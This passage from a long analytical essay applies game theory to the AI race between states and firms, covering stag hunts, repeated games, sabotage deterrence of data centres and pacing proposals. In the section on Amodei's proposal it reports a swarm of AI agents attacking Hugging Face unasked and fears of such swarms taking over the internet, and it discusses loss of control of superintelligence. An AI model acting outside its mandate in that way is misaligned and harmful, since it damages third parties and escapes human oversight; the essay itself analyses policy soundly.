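Advocates of cooperation also dispute the claim that racing helps alignment research by producing advanced systems to study. A large share of safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, and the answer is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Even if alignment succeeded, an obedient AGI could still help a small group seize power, or set off a series of disruptions that societies could not absorb. Preventing that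 takes laws, institutions and political agreements, which people cannot speed up at will and which are hard to debate when the research is secret.

These arguments lower P, the payoff when both sides race, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. A more destructive race gives both sides a stronger reason to want an agreement, but each would still do better by breaking it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether a lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. A small lead may not be enough, and the leader might need to be at the thirtieth level of capability while its competitor is at the fifteenth. Military strength may also depend on how many drones and other weapons a country can manufacture, not just on its software. Competitors can also steal the leader's technology. On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth would stop the most determined state attackers,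 the paper puts AI companies at two or three in 2025. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might still create a large lead. But it would also make loss of control more likely, and no government would hold the advantage if control were lost.

For these reasons they reduce T to 3 and say that racing is no longer the dominant choice, which is true only of strict dominance. With T equal to R, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and it gains if its rival races, so a cautious state would still race. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise R to 5 to reflect the benefits they expect from cooperation. Their case would be stronger if they considered that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, P could fall below S, and with R at 5 and T at 3, each side would do best by holding back whatever the other did.

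They concede that racing may be warranted against a rival certain to race whatever happens, but they take no position on that case because they think it unrealistic. Writing in 2025, they saw little government investment in the most advanced AI, and researchers still moved between countries. They add that a state that starts racing may persuade its rival to do the same. But a state can have good reason to race without being certain that its rival will. Taken literally, their final payoffs favour racing once a state thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, so the true threshold could be higher or lower.

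### Gains for people with different values

Brian Tomasik's argument for compromise in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) would apply even if a race carried no risk of catastrophe. His main example is two movements competing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end wild animals' suffering, even if most habitats disappear. If each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the expected value of competing is 50 for each.

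But the ecologists may care more about rare species and large animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this arrangement at about 60, which is better than a gamble worth 50. The bargain works because each side can get what it cares about most.

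The argument for compromise fails for anyone whose satisfaction grows faster than their share of resources. If the value of resources rises with their square, a guaranteed half is worth a quarter as much as the whole, while an even chance of getting the whole is worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare, but a government that regards anything short of supremacy as defeat would prefer the gamble too. Tomasik also accepts that any compromise will reflect power, so the stronger side gets more of what it wants.

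In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Tomasik applies the cooperative outlook to states. He argues that hostility makes governments more willing to neglect safety and to use AI as a weapon. He observes that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), also from the Center, makes the general claim that cooperation is "good for everyone".

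In a deliberately conservative calculation, Tomasik allows a 35% chance that efforts to promote cooperation would damage it, for example because activists upset a stable balance of deterrence. He also doubts part of the usual case against racing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replies that they would not share what they learned about making it more powerful either, so secrecy might slow the race as well as make it less safe.

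### What supporters propose

The proposals differ mainly in how much a state would lose if its partner cheated. A state would lose little by sharing research on technical safety or on preventing misuse, both of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, suggests that a committee of American and Chinese officials and outside experts maintain a common list of warning signs in AI models. He also wants the two governments to track dangerous AI agents made by malicious private groups, and to reopen academic exchanges. He wrote soon after a summit in Beijing, after which President Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". But a state can take part in all of these modest projects while still racing to develop AI.

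Binding rules are more demanding. Governments could require safety tests and monitor dangerous capabilities without limiting how powerful a system may become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if developers lose more by breaking the rules than by following them, careful developers gain an advantage over reckless ones.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the statement's signatories, and cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence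 until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

The Statement declares an aim but does not propose treaty terms. Katzke and Futerman outline a treaty that would cover only projects to build the most advanced general-purpose systems, because they consider a treaty on all AI infeasible. Separate agreements could deal with autonomous drones, cyberweapons and systems able to design biological weapons. Supporters disagree about enforcement. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, urged states to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of conflict may be enough to keep them to the agreement.

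Others would replace national projects with a single international one, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. If every major power joined, there would be nobody left to race against, but the danger of concentrated power would remain because whoever ran the consortium would hold that power.

### Will any one state choose it?

Critics of the Statement argue that even if a mutual moratorium would leave all states better off, each would still have a reason to break it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Most supporters want a mutual moratorium, but every government would decide for itself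 whether to join and comply.

Tomasik himself quotes the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who in 1986 found no agreement that had stopped a technological change the United States wanted when it signed and could have achieved while the agreement lasted. This suggests that states give up only what they did not much want. But Greenwood's test may be too strict. A government may stop wanting a weapon because its rival has offered to give it up too, and by this test, a successful bargain would then appear to have had no effect.

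Katzke and Futerman's main reply is that states in a stag hunt need only enough confidence in each other to cooperate. They even suggest that two states could gain this confidence simply by showing that they are rational. That claim is too strong, because rational states can also get stuck racing each other.

Their own example shows why cooperation is difficult. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build, although it knows it is putting humanity at risk. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% to reverse that decision. It is not enough for American leaders to agree that everyone would be better off if nobody built it.

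Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a formal model in which restraint can serve a state's own interest if losing control would be harmful enough. Restraint still fails in two of the model's four situations. When rivals are nearly level, both may race for fear of being overtaken. When one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other takes the chance to catch up. They think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing as more people worry about losing control. Their evidence for this trend includes open letters and opinion polls, which are better evidence of what scientists and citizens fear than of what leaders would give up. Two of the paper's authors also belong to the institute that published the Statement.

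Another reply is to change the incentives. Tomasik compares states to hockey players, who may skip helmets when they are optional but still support a rule requiring everyone to wear them. In the same way, a government tempted to cheat might welcome enforcement that also bound its rivals. But nobody has the kind of power over a nuclear state that a hockey league has over its players. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point and admit that few concrete proposals exist for anything stronger. Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment between states could change the incentives when survival is at stake.

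Cooperative approaches rely on verification. If each state could see the other cheat, neither would gain by cheating, because its rival would start racing too. For this to work, a state must detect cheating early enough to respond, and it must remain able and willing to race.

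## The case for conditional cooperation

Under conditional cooperation, a state restrains itself as long as its rival does the same, and threatens to retaliate if the rival stops. Supporters share the adversarial camp's doubts about promises and the cooperative camp's fear of a race. They think a state will keep an agreement if its rival can detect a breach and punish it. Similarly, two traders without a contract may deal honestly because each wants the other's business next year.

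### Why meeting again matters

Suppose two rival states play the prisoner's dilemma once a year with no fixed end. A state's discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today. A low δ may mean that leaders are impatient or doubt the game will continue next year.

The harshest conditional strategy is the grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. If both sides follow it, each receives R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that defects gets T once and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

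R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the condition is δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. A state that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's can therefore rationally cooperate, even without a world authority or goodwill.

But racing every year is also an equilibrium, because A should race if it expects B to race whatever happens. The table compares the two plans at δ = 0.9, with payoffs averaged so that 3 is equivalent to receiving 3 every year.

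| Repeated game, δ = 0.9 | B follows the grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| **A always races** | 2.2, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. By the earlier formula, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 20% likely to follow the grim trigger. At δ = 0.6 it would have to be 80% sure, and at δ = 1/2 it would have to be certain. Restraint is therefore possible once the grim-trigger condition is met, but a state that is unsure of its rival needs a δ well above 1/2.

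Experiments support this. Researchers cannot make people play forever, so after each round a random draw decides whether there will be another, and the probability of continuing serves as δ. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled many such experiments, with more than 2,000 subjects and 150,000 choices, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). People cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was a good bet even for someone quite unsure what the other player would do.

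One of their earlier experiments shows the difference. Defecting alone paid 50, mutual defection 25 and cooperating alone 12, and in some sessions mutual cooperation paid 40. In those sessions, the grim-trigger condition is δ ≥ 0.4, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always defect needs δ to be at least about 0.61. The two values tested, 1/2 and 3/4, both satisfy the first condition, but as subjects gained experience, cooperation took hold only at 3/4.

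### Tit-for-tat and the problem of mistakes

The grim trigger strategy never cooperates again after the other player defects once, so most advocates of conditional cooperation prefer something milder. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, as he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The first tournament had 14 entries, and each pair played 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

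The top eight programs in the first tournament never defected first, and the most unforgiving of them finished near the bottom of that group. Tit-for-tat never outscored the program it was playing. It won because its good results with many partners gave it the highest total. This offers little reassurance to a government that has a single great rival and cares strongly about relative gains.

Tit-for-tat's other weakness is that it copies mistakes. Suppose two states both play it and A breaks the agreement by accident. B retaliates the next year while A cooperates, A retaliates the year after, and so on. Each gets 4 and 0 in alternate years, an average of about 2, which is no better than racing.

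Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) studied cooperation in repeated games with errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. In their main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight, and players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. With that many errors, two players using the grim trigger would have only about a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without a breakdown. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and a cooperative act gave the other player between 1.5 and 4 times what it cost, depending on the treatment. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they let a first defection pass. Many were also forgiving and tried to restore cooperation after punishing.

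The subjects were playing for modest sums, so letting one defection pass cost them very little. A government can be equally patient over a tariff or a few extra missiles, but it has more reason to worry about a technology that might decide the whole contest at once.

### When one betrayal may be enough

In the standard model, the victim of a betrayal always survives to punish it. Suppose instead that a single defection wins outright with probability w. The defector gets T now, and then T for ever if it has won or P for ever if it has not. Restraint is at least as good when

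R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[wT + (1 − w)P].

With the same payoffs as before, the condition for restraint becomes δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, restraint fails once w passes about 44%. If w is above one half, restraint fails however patient the players are. The gunslingers' problem therefore gets worse by degrees as w rises.

The limit depends on the stakes. If permanent victory were worth 10 a year rather than 4, restraint would fail once w passed 11%. If the race were more dangerous, so that P was 1 rather than 2, restraint could survive until w reached 63%. Believing that the race risks a shared catastrophe therefore supports conditional cooperation, while believing that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage undermines it, and many people in the AI debate believe both.

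A high w also makes forgiveness riskier. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a lenient state that waits for a second violation before responding gives its rival two attempts and a 36% chance of winning. Strategies that were patient with errors did well in the experiments, but here a cheater would exploit that patience.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe a more gradual contest. Two AI firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while AI safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When pacing, the firms advance together at speed g. If one gets ahead of the other, the other races to catch up, so the lead does not last.

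From a tie at the edge of safety, pacing is worth at least as much to both as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where h summarises the risk of disaster from racing, α is the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own progress, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. The right-hand side is the extra growth in profit that two firms would get by racing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the risk has to be equivalent to at least a 10% annual hazard.

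Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate levels, and only pacing is when the risk is high enough. They also show that the threat of a future race can keep firms from racing now, though less reliably when a firm can temporarily hide its progress. Faster safety research helps, but even very fast research does not remove the racing equilibrium.

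Their firms have two advantages that rival states may lack. A firm that falls behind can always start again, and its profits never fall to zero, however large a rival's lead, so nothing in the model corresponds to w. In the model, safety knowledge also grows at the same speed whatever the firms do, but some supporters of racing say it grows mainly through work on the most advanced systems.

Any practical version must specify what triggers the threatened response and who can observe that trigger. It also needs a way to restore cooperation if somebody has made a mistake. The proposals below differ considerably on these points.

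### Small steps in 1963

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start cooperating when neither side trusts the other. One state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the reply, and invites the other to do something similar. If the other does, the next concession can be larger. If the other tries to take advantage, the first state resists. The first state keeps its main forces intact throughout. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. It differs from tit-for-tat chiefly in that a state may offer several concessions before it receives any.

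In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), Amitai Etzioni wrote that he thought President Kennedy had come close to testing the idea. On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy called for a less hostile view of the Soviet Union and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Khrushchev welcomed it and announced that his country would stop producing strategic bombers. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen, and the United States dropped one about Hungary's delegation to the United Nations. Later in June the two countries agreed to set up a "hot line" for direct communication, and on 5 August they signed a treaty with Britain banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

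Neither side gave up much in its opening steps. The United States had recently completed a large series of atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union was relying more on missiles than on bombers. The steps were weaker evidence of good intentions because they gave up so little, but leaders could risk them for the same reason. If Khrushchev had ignored the speech, Kennedy could have resumed testing and lost only a little time. A test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect, so neither side was likely to mistake compliance for cheating.

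Etzioni's case supports Osgood but doesn't prove him right. The powers had been negotiating about a test ban since 1958, and the missile crisis had frightened both, so the treaty might have come anyway, although probably not within eight weeks. The exchange also slowed in the autumn, before Kennedy's death, so it shows how rivals can start to reduce tension but is weaker evidence of whether they can continue. It would be hard to find an equally small first step for a capability that was nearly decisive.

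### Arms control as competition

Osgood hoped that concessions would make rivals less hostile. *Competitive Arms Control* (Maurer 2022) examines American leaders who did not share this hope. Maurer argues that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger used the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union partly to gain an advantage. The Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, while Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. A freeze on missile numbers would limit the Soviet buildup and leave the United States free to exploit its lead in technology.

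The 1972 interim agreement fits this account. For five years it limited the United States to 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to about 1,600. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States had already begun to deploy missiles whose warheads could hit separate targets.

A bargain of this kind answers part of Grieco's objection about relative gains. Two states that each care about getting ahead can still agree if they expect different kinds of weapon to matter most. One of them may be wrong. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed its own missiles with multiple warheads, and because many of these missiles were larger than American ones, American strategists began to fear the weapons that the agreement had not limited.

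The threat behind SALT was that the other side would start building again. Satellites could count missile silos, a joint commission could discuss suspicious activity, and an extra hundred missiles would not have disarmed either superpower. Each side therefore had time to ask questions before responding. Maurer's case shows that hostile states can bargain for advantage when w is low, a condition Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove.

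### Threatening the data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) try to restore that condition through a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks that spoil the training of a system, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already roughly in this position, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

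Their proposal is to punish earlier, by sabotaging the project before it produces superintelligence, because a victim that waits until then may have no next round in which to retaliate. Suppose w is 60% and δ is 0.9, so that restraint fails. If sabotage stopped more than about a quarter of attempts, w would fall below 44% and restraint would again be the better choice, so sabotage would not have to be reliable.

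A state that acts early also has to act on a forecast. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that it can hardly mistake for anything else, but under MAIM a state has to judge that a rival's project is about to become decisive, when the data centre may look much like any other. It may watch the rival's chips and buildings and still miss an advance in the software. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) raised this difficulty in his reply, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, also doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

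Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. These measures would make a mistake less deadly. A state can also rebuild a computer cluster, unlike a population. But covert sabotage creates its own risk of mistakes, because engineers might blame an ordinary failure on a foreign enemy. And although an attack that demands little of the attacker makes the threat more believable, by Powell's inequality it can also tempt a state to strike a rival that has kept its word.

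The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) makes a similar threat part of an agreement. In this scenario from the non-profit known for *AI 2027*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Fudenberg and Koh group the plan with MAIM because the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres would help to sustain the cooperation. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, and the least bad plan it knows of, rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only delay it until the world is ready.

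A slowdown may be easier to enforce than a complete ban because a small secret project adds little while both countries keep large, open ones running. Aschenbrenner reasoned similarly about reducing nuclear arsenals to very low numbers. Ten extra years also leave time to investigate an apparent breach before anyone responds with force. But both governments would have to stay committed for a decade, and a detailed scenario can show that such a path is coherent without showing that it is likely.

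### Pressing a rival to accept a gain

Eric Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) proposes that one state press another towards an arrangement that would benefit both, whereas most coercion tries to extract a concession. Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, believes advanced AI could design and produce defensive weapons on a huge scale, together with ways to check that they are defensive. States might then become secure without threatening one another, but officials do not pursue this because they think it impossible.

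Drexler's illustrative payoffs are 95 for each side if both cooperate, 100 for a side that achieves domination and −100 for its victim. If both seek domination, each takes a gamble that could end anywhere between victory and ruin. Drexler says informed, rational states that trust each other would cooperate, but his payoffs do not quite support this. If the gamble is worth 0 on average, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state sure that its rival would cooperate could still gain 5 by seeking domination.

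In a repeated game, however, a temptation this small hardly matters. Grim trigger can sustain restraint with a discount factor (δ) of only 0.05, and at δ = 0.9 restraint holds until w reaches about 94%. This result depends almost entirely on the claim that sharing an abundant future is worth nearly as much as ruling it. Drexler admits in a note that his figures reflect material welfare and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory.

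He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threat commits a state to a punishment it might not want to carry out. A warning describes what will follow from the situation itself, for example that a continued arms race could destroy both countries. Warnings need less credibility and give less offence. He adds that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, the rejection may reveal hostile intentions, and more military preparation would be a natural response.

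This trigger is hard to read. Drexler lists ignorance, institutional habit and distrust among the obstacles to cooperation, and a government held back by any of them could look much like a hostile one. A rival's new weapons would also look the same whether they were a natural response or the start of a bid for domination. Drexler leaves some room to recover from errors, since he wants the transition to proceed in steps and accepts that either side may press the other. But most of the defences and inspection methods that would make the offer attractive do not exist yet.

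### Slowing down by the length of the lead

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a conditional proposal to slow the improvement of AI. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of agents from his competitor OpenAI had attacked the company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Anthropic had reported less severe incidents with its own systems.

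He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want a halt.

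Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators before anyone else had agreed, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This resembles Osgood's method, applied between companies. An evaluator inside a company could see a breach that a competitor could not, and could ask for an explanation before the other companies abandoned their restraint. That requires real access, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) says the companies have not fully granted it.

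Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the race to slow down. Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this objection by proposing legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. At least within one country, a law would enforce restraint through a public penalty instead of the threat that competitors will start racing again.

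China is harder to fit into the plan. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose the lead is 12 months, and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After two years, the lead is gone and the Americans have gained one extra year. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That matches the year or two Amodei wants for safety, but only if the United States uses up its whole lead by slowing down.

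The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder would keep advanced chips from China, widen the American lead over three to five years and use that lead to negotiate. The talks could begin with narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later reach a mutual limit on the pace of AI development. But the lead would take years to build, and he expects serious danger within months. Bauschard adds that a large lead could provoke a preventive attack.

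The plan also offers China little reward for restraint. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while maintaining export controls, so a Chinese government that showed restraint would apparently still face them. Tit-for-tat requires some reward for good conduct. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests that the two sides start from what each stands to lose, as in the SALT negotiations. A hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has since announced and Amodei has welcomed, is closer to the small first steps of 1963.

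The early replies from China and the United States were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes this has little reason to accept even a well-enforced bargain, unless he also comes to think that the winner could be destroyed too.

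## How large a danger must be before rivals share an interest in restraint

When a danger threatens two rivals, each weighs it against what it could gain by going ahead alone and what it could lose if only the other went ahead. The shared danger therefore does not by itself give them a reason to hold back. Recent models quantify this comparison for advanced AI. Experiments with real money, most designed to imitate climate negotiations, test whether people respond to a shared danger as such models predict.

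### The chance of disaster that changes the game

The simplest model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds and keeps control, it gains W and the other loses W. But with probability q the builder loses control, and the resulting disaster gives both sides D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the winner again loses control with probability q.

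Writing |D| for the size of the disaster, the four payoffs are:

- T, building alone: (1 − q)W − q|D|
- R, neither builds: 0
- P, both build: −q|D|
- S, holding back alone: −(1 − q)W − q|D|

W drops out of P because an even chance of winning or losing W is worth nothing on average. As long as q lies between 0 and 1, R is larger than P and P is larger than S. Only the position of T can change. Building alone beats mutual restraint when (1 − q)W > q|D|, which rearranges to

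q < W/(W + |D|).

Call the right-hand side q\*. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt.

If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, q\* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It is 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad, and 50% if disaster is only as bad as victory is good. Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%" therefore assumes that extinction is no worse than victory is good. One reader of the essay partly defended this valuation, arguing that the winner might get to use the resources of the whole reachable universe, and that a leader who expects AI to cure ageing might gain centuries of life. A government that mainly wants its country to survive would put q\* much lower.

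The essay compares this with a fear during the Manhattan Project that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicists calculated that this was very unlikely. If they had found it likely, even countries at war with each other would have shared an interest in not building the bomb.

The formula for q\* does not include how bad it is to lose the race, because T and R both describe what happens when the rival holds back. The fear of defeat therefore cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much the two sides need to trust each other.

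### How much trust restraint needs

By the general formula for stag hunts given earlier, a side should hold back if it thinks the other will do so with probability of at least (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)]. In this model P − S is (1 − q)W and R − T is q|D| − (1 − q)W. The two add up to q|D|, so the necessary confidence is

p\* = (1 − q)W/(q|D|).

With |D| = 9W and q = 15%, p\* is 0.85/(0.15 × 9) = 0.85/1.35, or about 63%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of q, with payoffs in units of W.

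| Chance of disaster, q | Building alone (T) | Both build (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game | Confidence needed, p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint never pays |
| 10% | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | Borderline | 100% |
| 15% | −0.50 | −1.35 | −2.20 | Stag hunt | 63% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 30% | −2.00 | −2.70 | −3.40 | Stag hunt | 26% |
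| 50% | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Stag hunt | 11% |

A danger only a little above q\* does little to encourage restraint. A government that puts q at 15% would rather hold back than build alone, but it will still build if it thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back. If it puts q at 30%, it can hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably build.

Now suppose defeat in the race means a loss of 3W instead of W, because it would bring permanent tyranny. The game still becomes a stag hunt at 10%, but at q = 20% the necessary confidence rises from 44% to 62%. Those who most fear a rival's victory, as Aschenbrenner does, therefore need the most assurance. The essay argues that a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, and that verification and assurance are the hard part.

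### Is restraint worth nothing?

The assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence is doubtful. Restraint could be worth less than 0, because both countries would give up medicines and economic growth AI might have brought, or because the agreement might collapse after a few years. It could also be worth more than 0, because a pause might give researchers time to learn how to control superintelligence, so somebody could build it later at much lower risk.

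If mutual restraint is worth r to each side, the threshold becomes

q\* = (W − r)/(W + |D|).

With |D| = 9W, q\* rises from 10% to 15% if restraint leaves each side worse off by half of W (the pessimistic case), and falls to 5% if restraint leaves each side better off by half of W (the optimistic case). At q = 20%, the confidence needed is 62% in the pessimistic case and 35% in the optimistic one. The pessimistic case also creates a deadlock when q is below about 5.6%, because both sides would rather race each other than both stop. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger and still disagree about a treaty, because one expects the pause to be productive and the other expects it to be wasted.

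The essay also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, because whichever machine comes first can defeat later ones or stop them from becoming superintelligent. In a reply to a reader, the author considers what happens if the second machine can also cause a disaster, with the same probability as the first and independently of it. If q is 15%, the danger when both build is then 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Because a second machine now adds danger, a side whose rival is already building does better to hold back whenever q|D| > W. With |D| = 9W, this means any q above 11%. The game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11%. Above that it is harmony, in which neither side needs to trust the other.

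The extra danger may instead come from haste. *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes teams that neglect safety in order to finish first. Suppose a state runs a 5% risk if it builds without competition and a 20% risk in a race. With |D| = 9W, the payoffs are 0.5 for building alone, 0 for mutual restraint, −1.4 for holding back alone and −1.8 for a race. This is a game of chicken, which rewards the side that refuses to give way. A large danger can therefore encourage threats instead of restraint if it comes mainly from racing and each side thinks it could build safely without competition.

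### Restraint that can change from day to day

A state in this model decides once, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. The 2026 preprint by Fudenberg and Koh allows for this. Its two firms can race at speed 1 or keep to g, the speed at which safety knowledge advances. A firm with capability A earns profits proportional to e^(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

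The condition for pacing given in the previous section is easiest to derive if disaster strikes at a constant rate h whenever the leading firm is beyond the safe level. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β until disaster ends them. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no danger. Pacing is at least as good for both when the danger they avoid is no smaller than the growth they give up:

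h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens faces a different calculation. If it is slightly ahead, it can still remove the danger for a while by slowing to speed g. But it gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits, and the rival's progress goes on hurting it as before. It gains by slowing down only when

h > (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

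| Danger, h | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing. Firms that start level at the safe limit cannot sustain pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing. Racing under all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium |

The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows down too. Racing and pacing can both be equilibria between the cutoffs because a firm receives this benefit only if its rival responds. This middle region shrinks as β does, so firms that hardly hurt one another by advancing have little need to trust each other.

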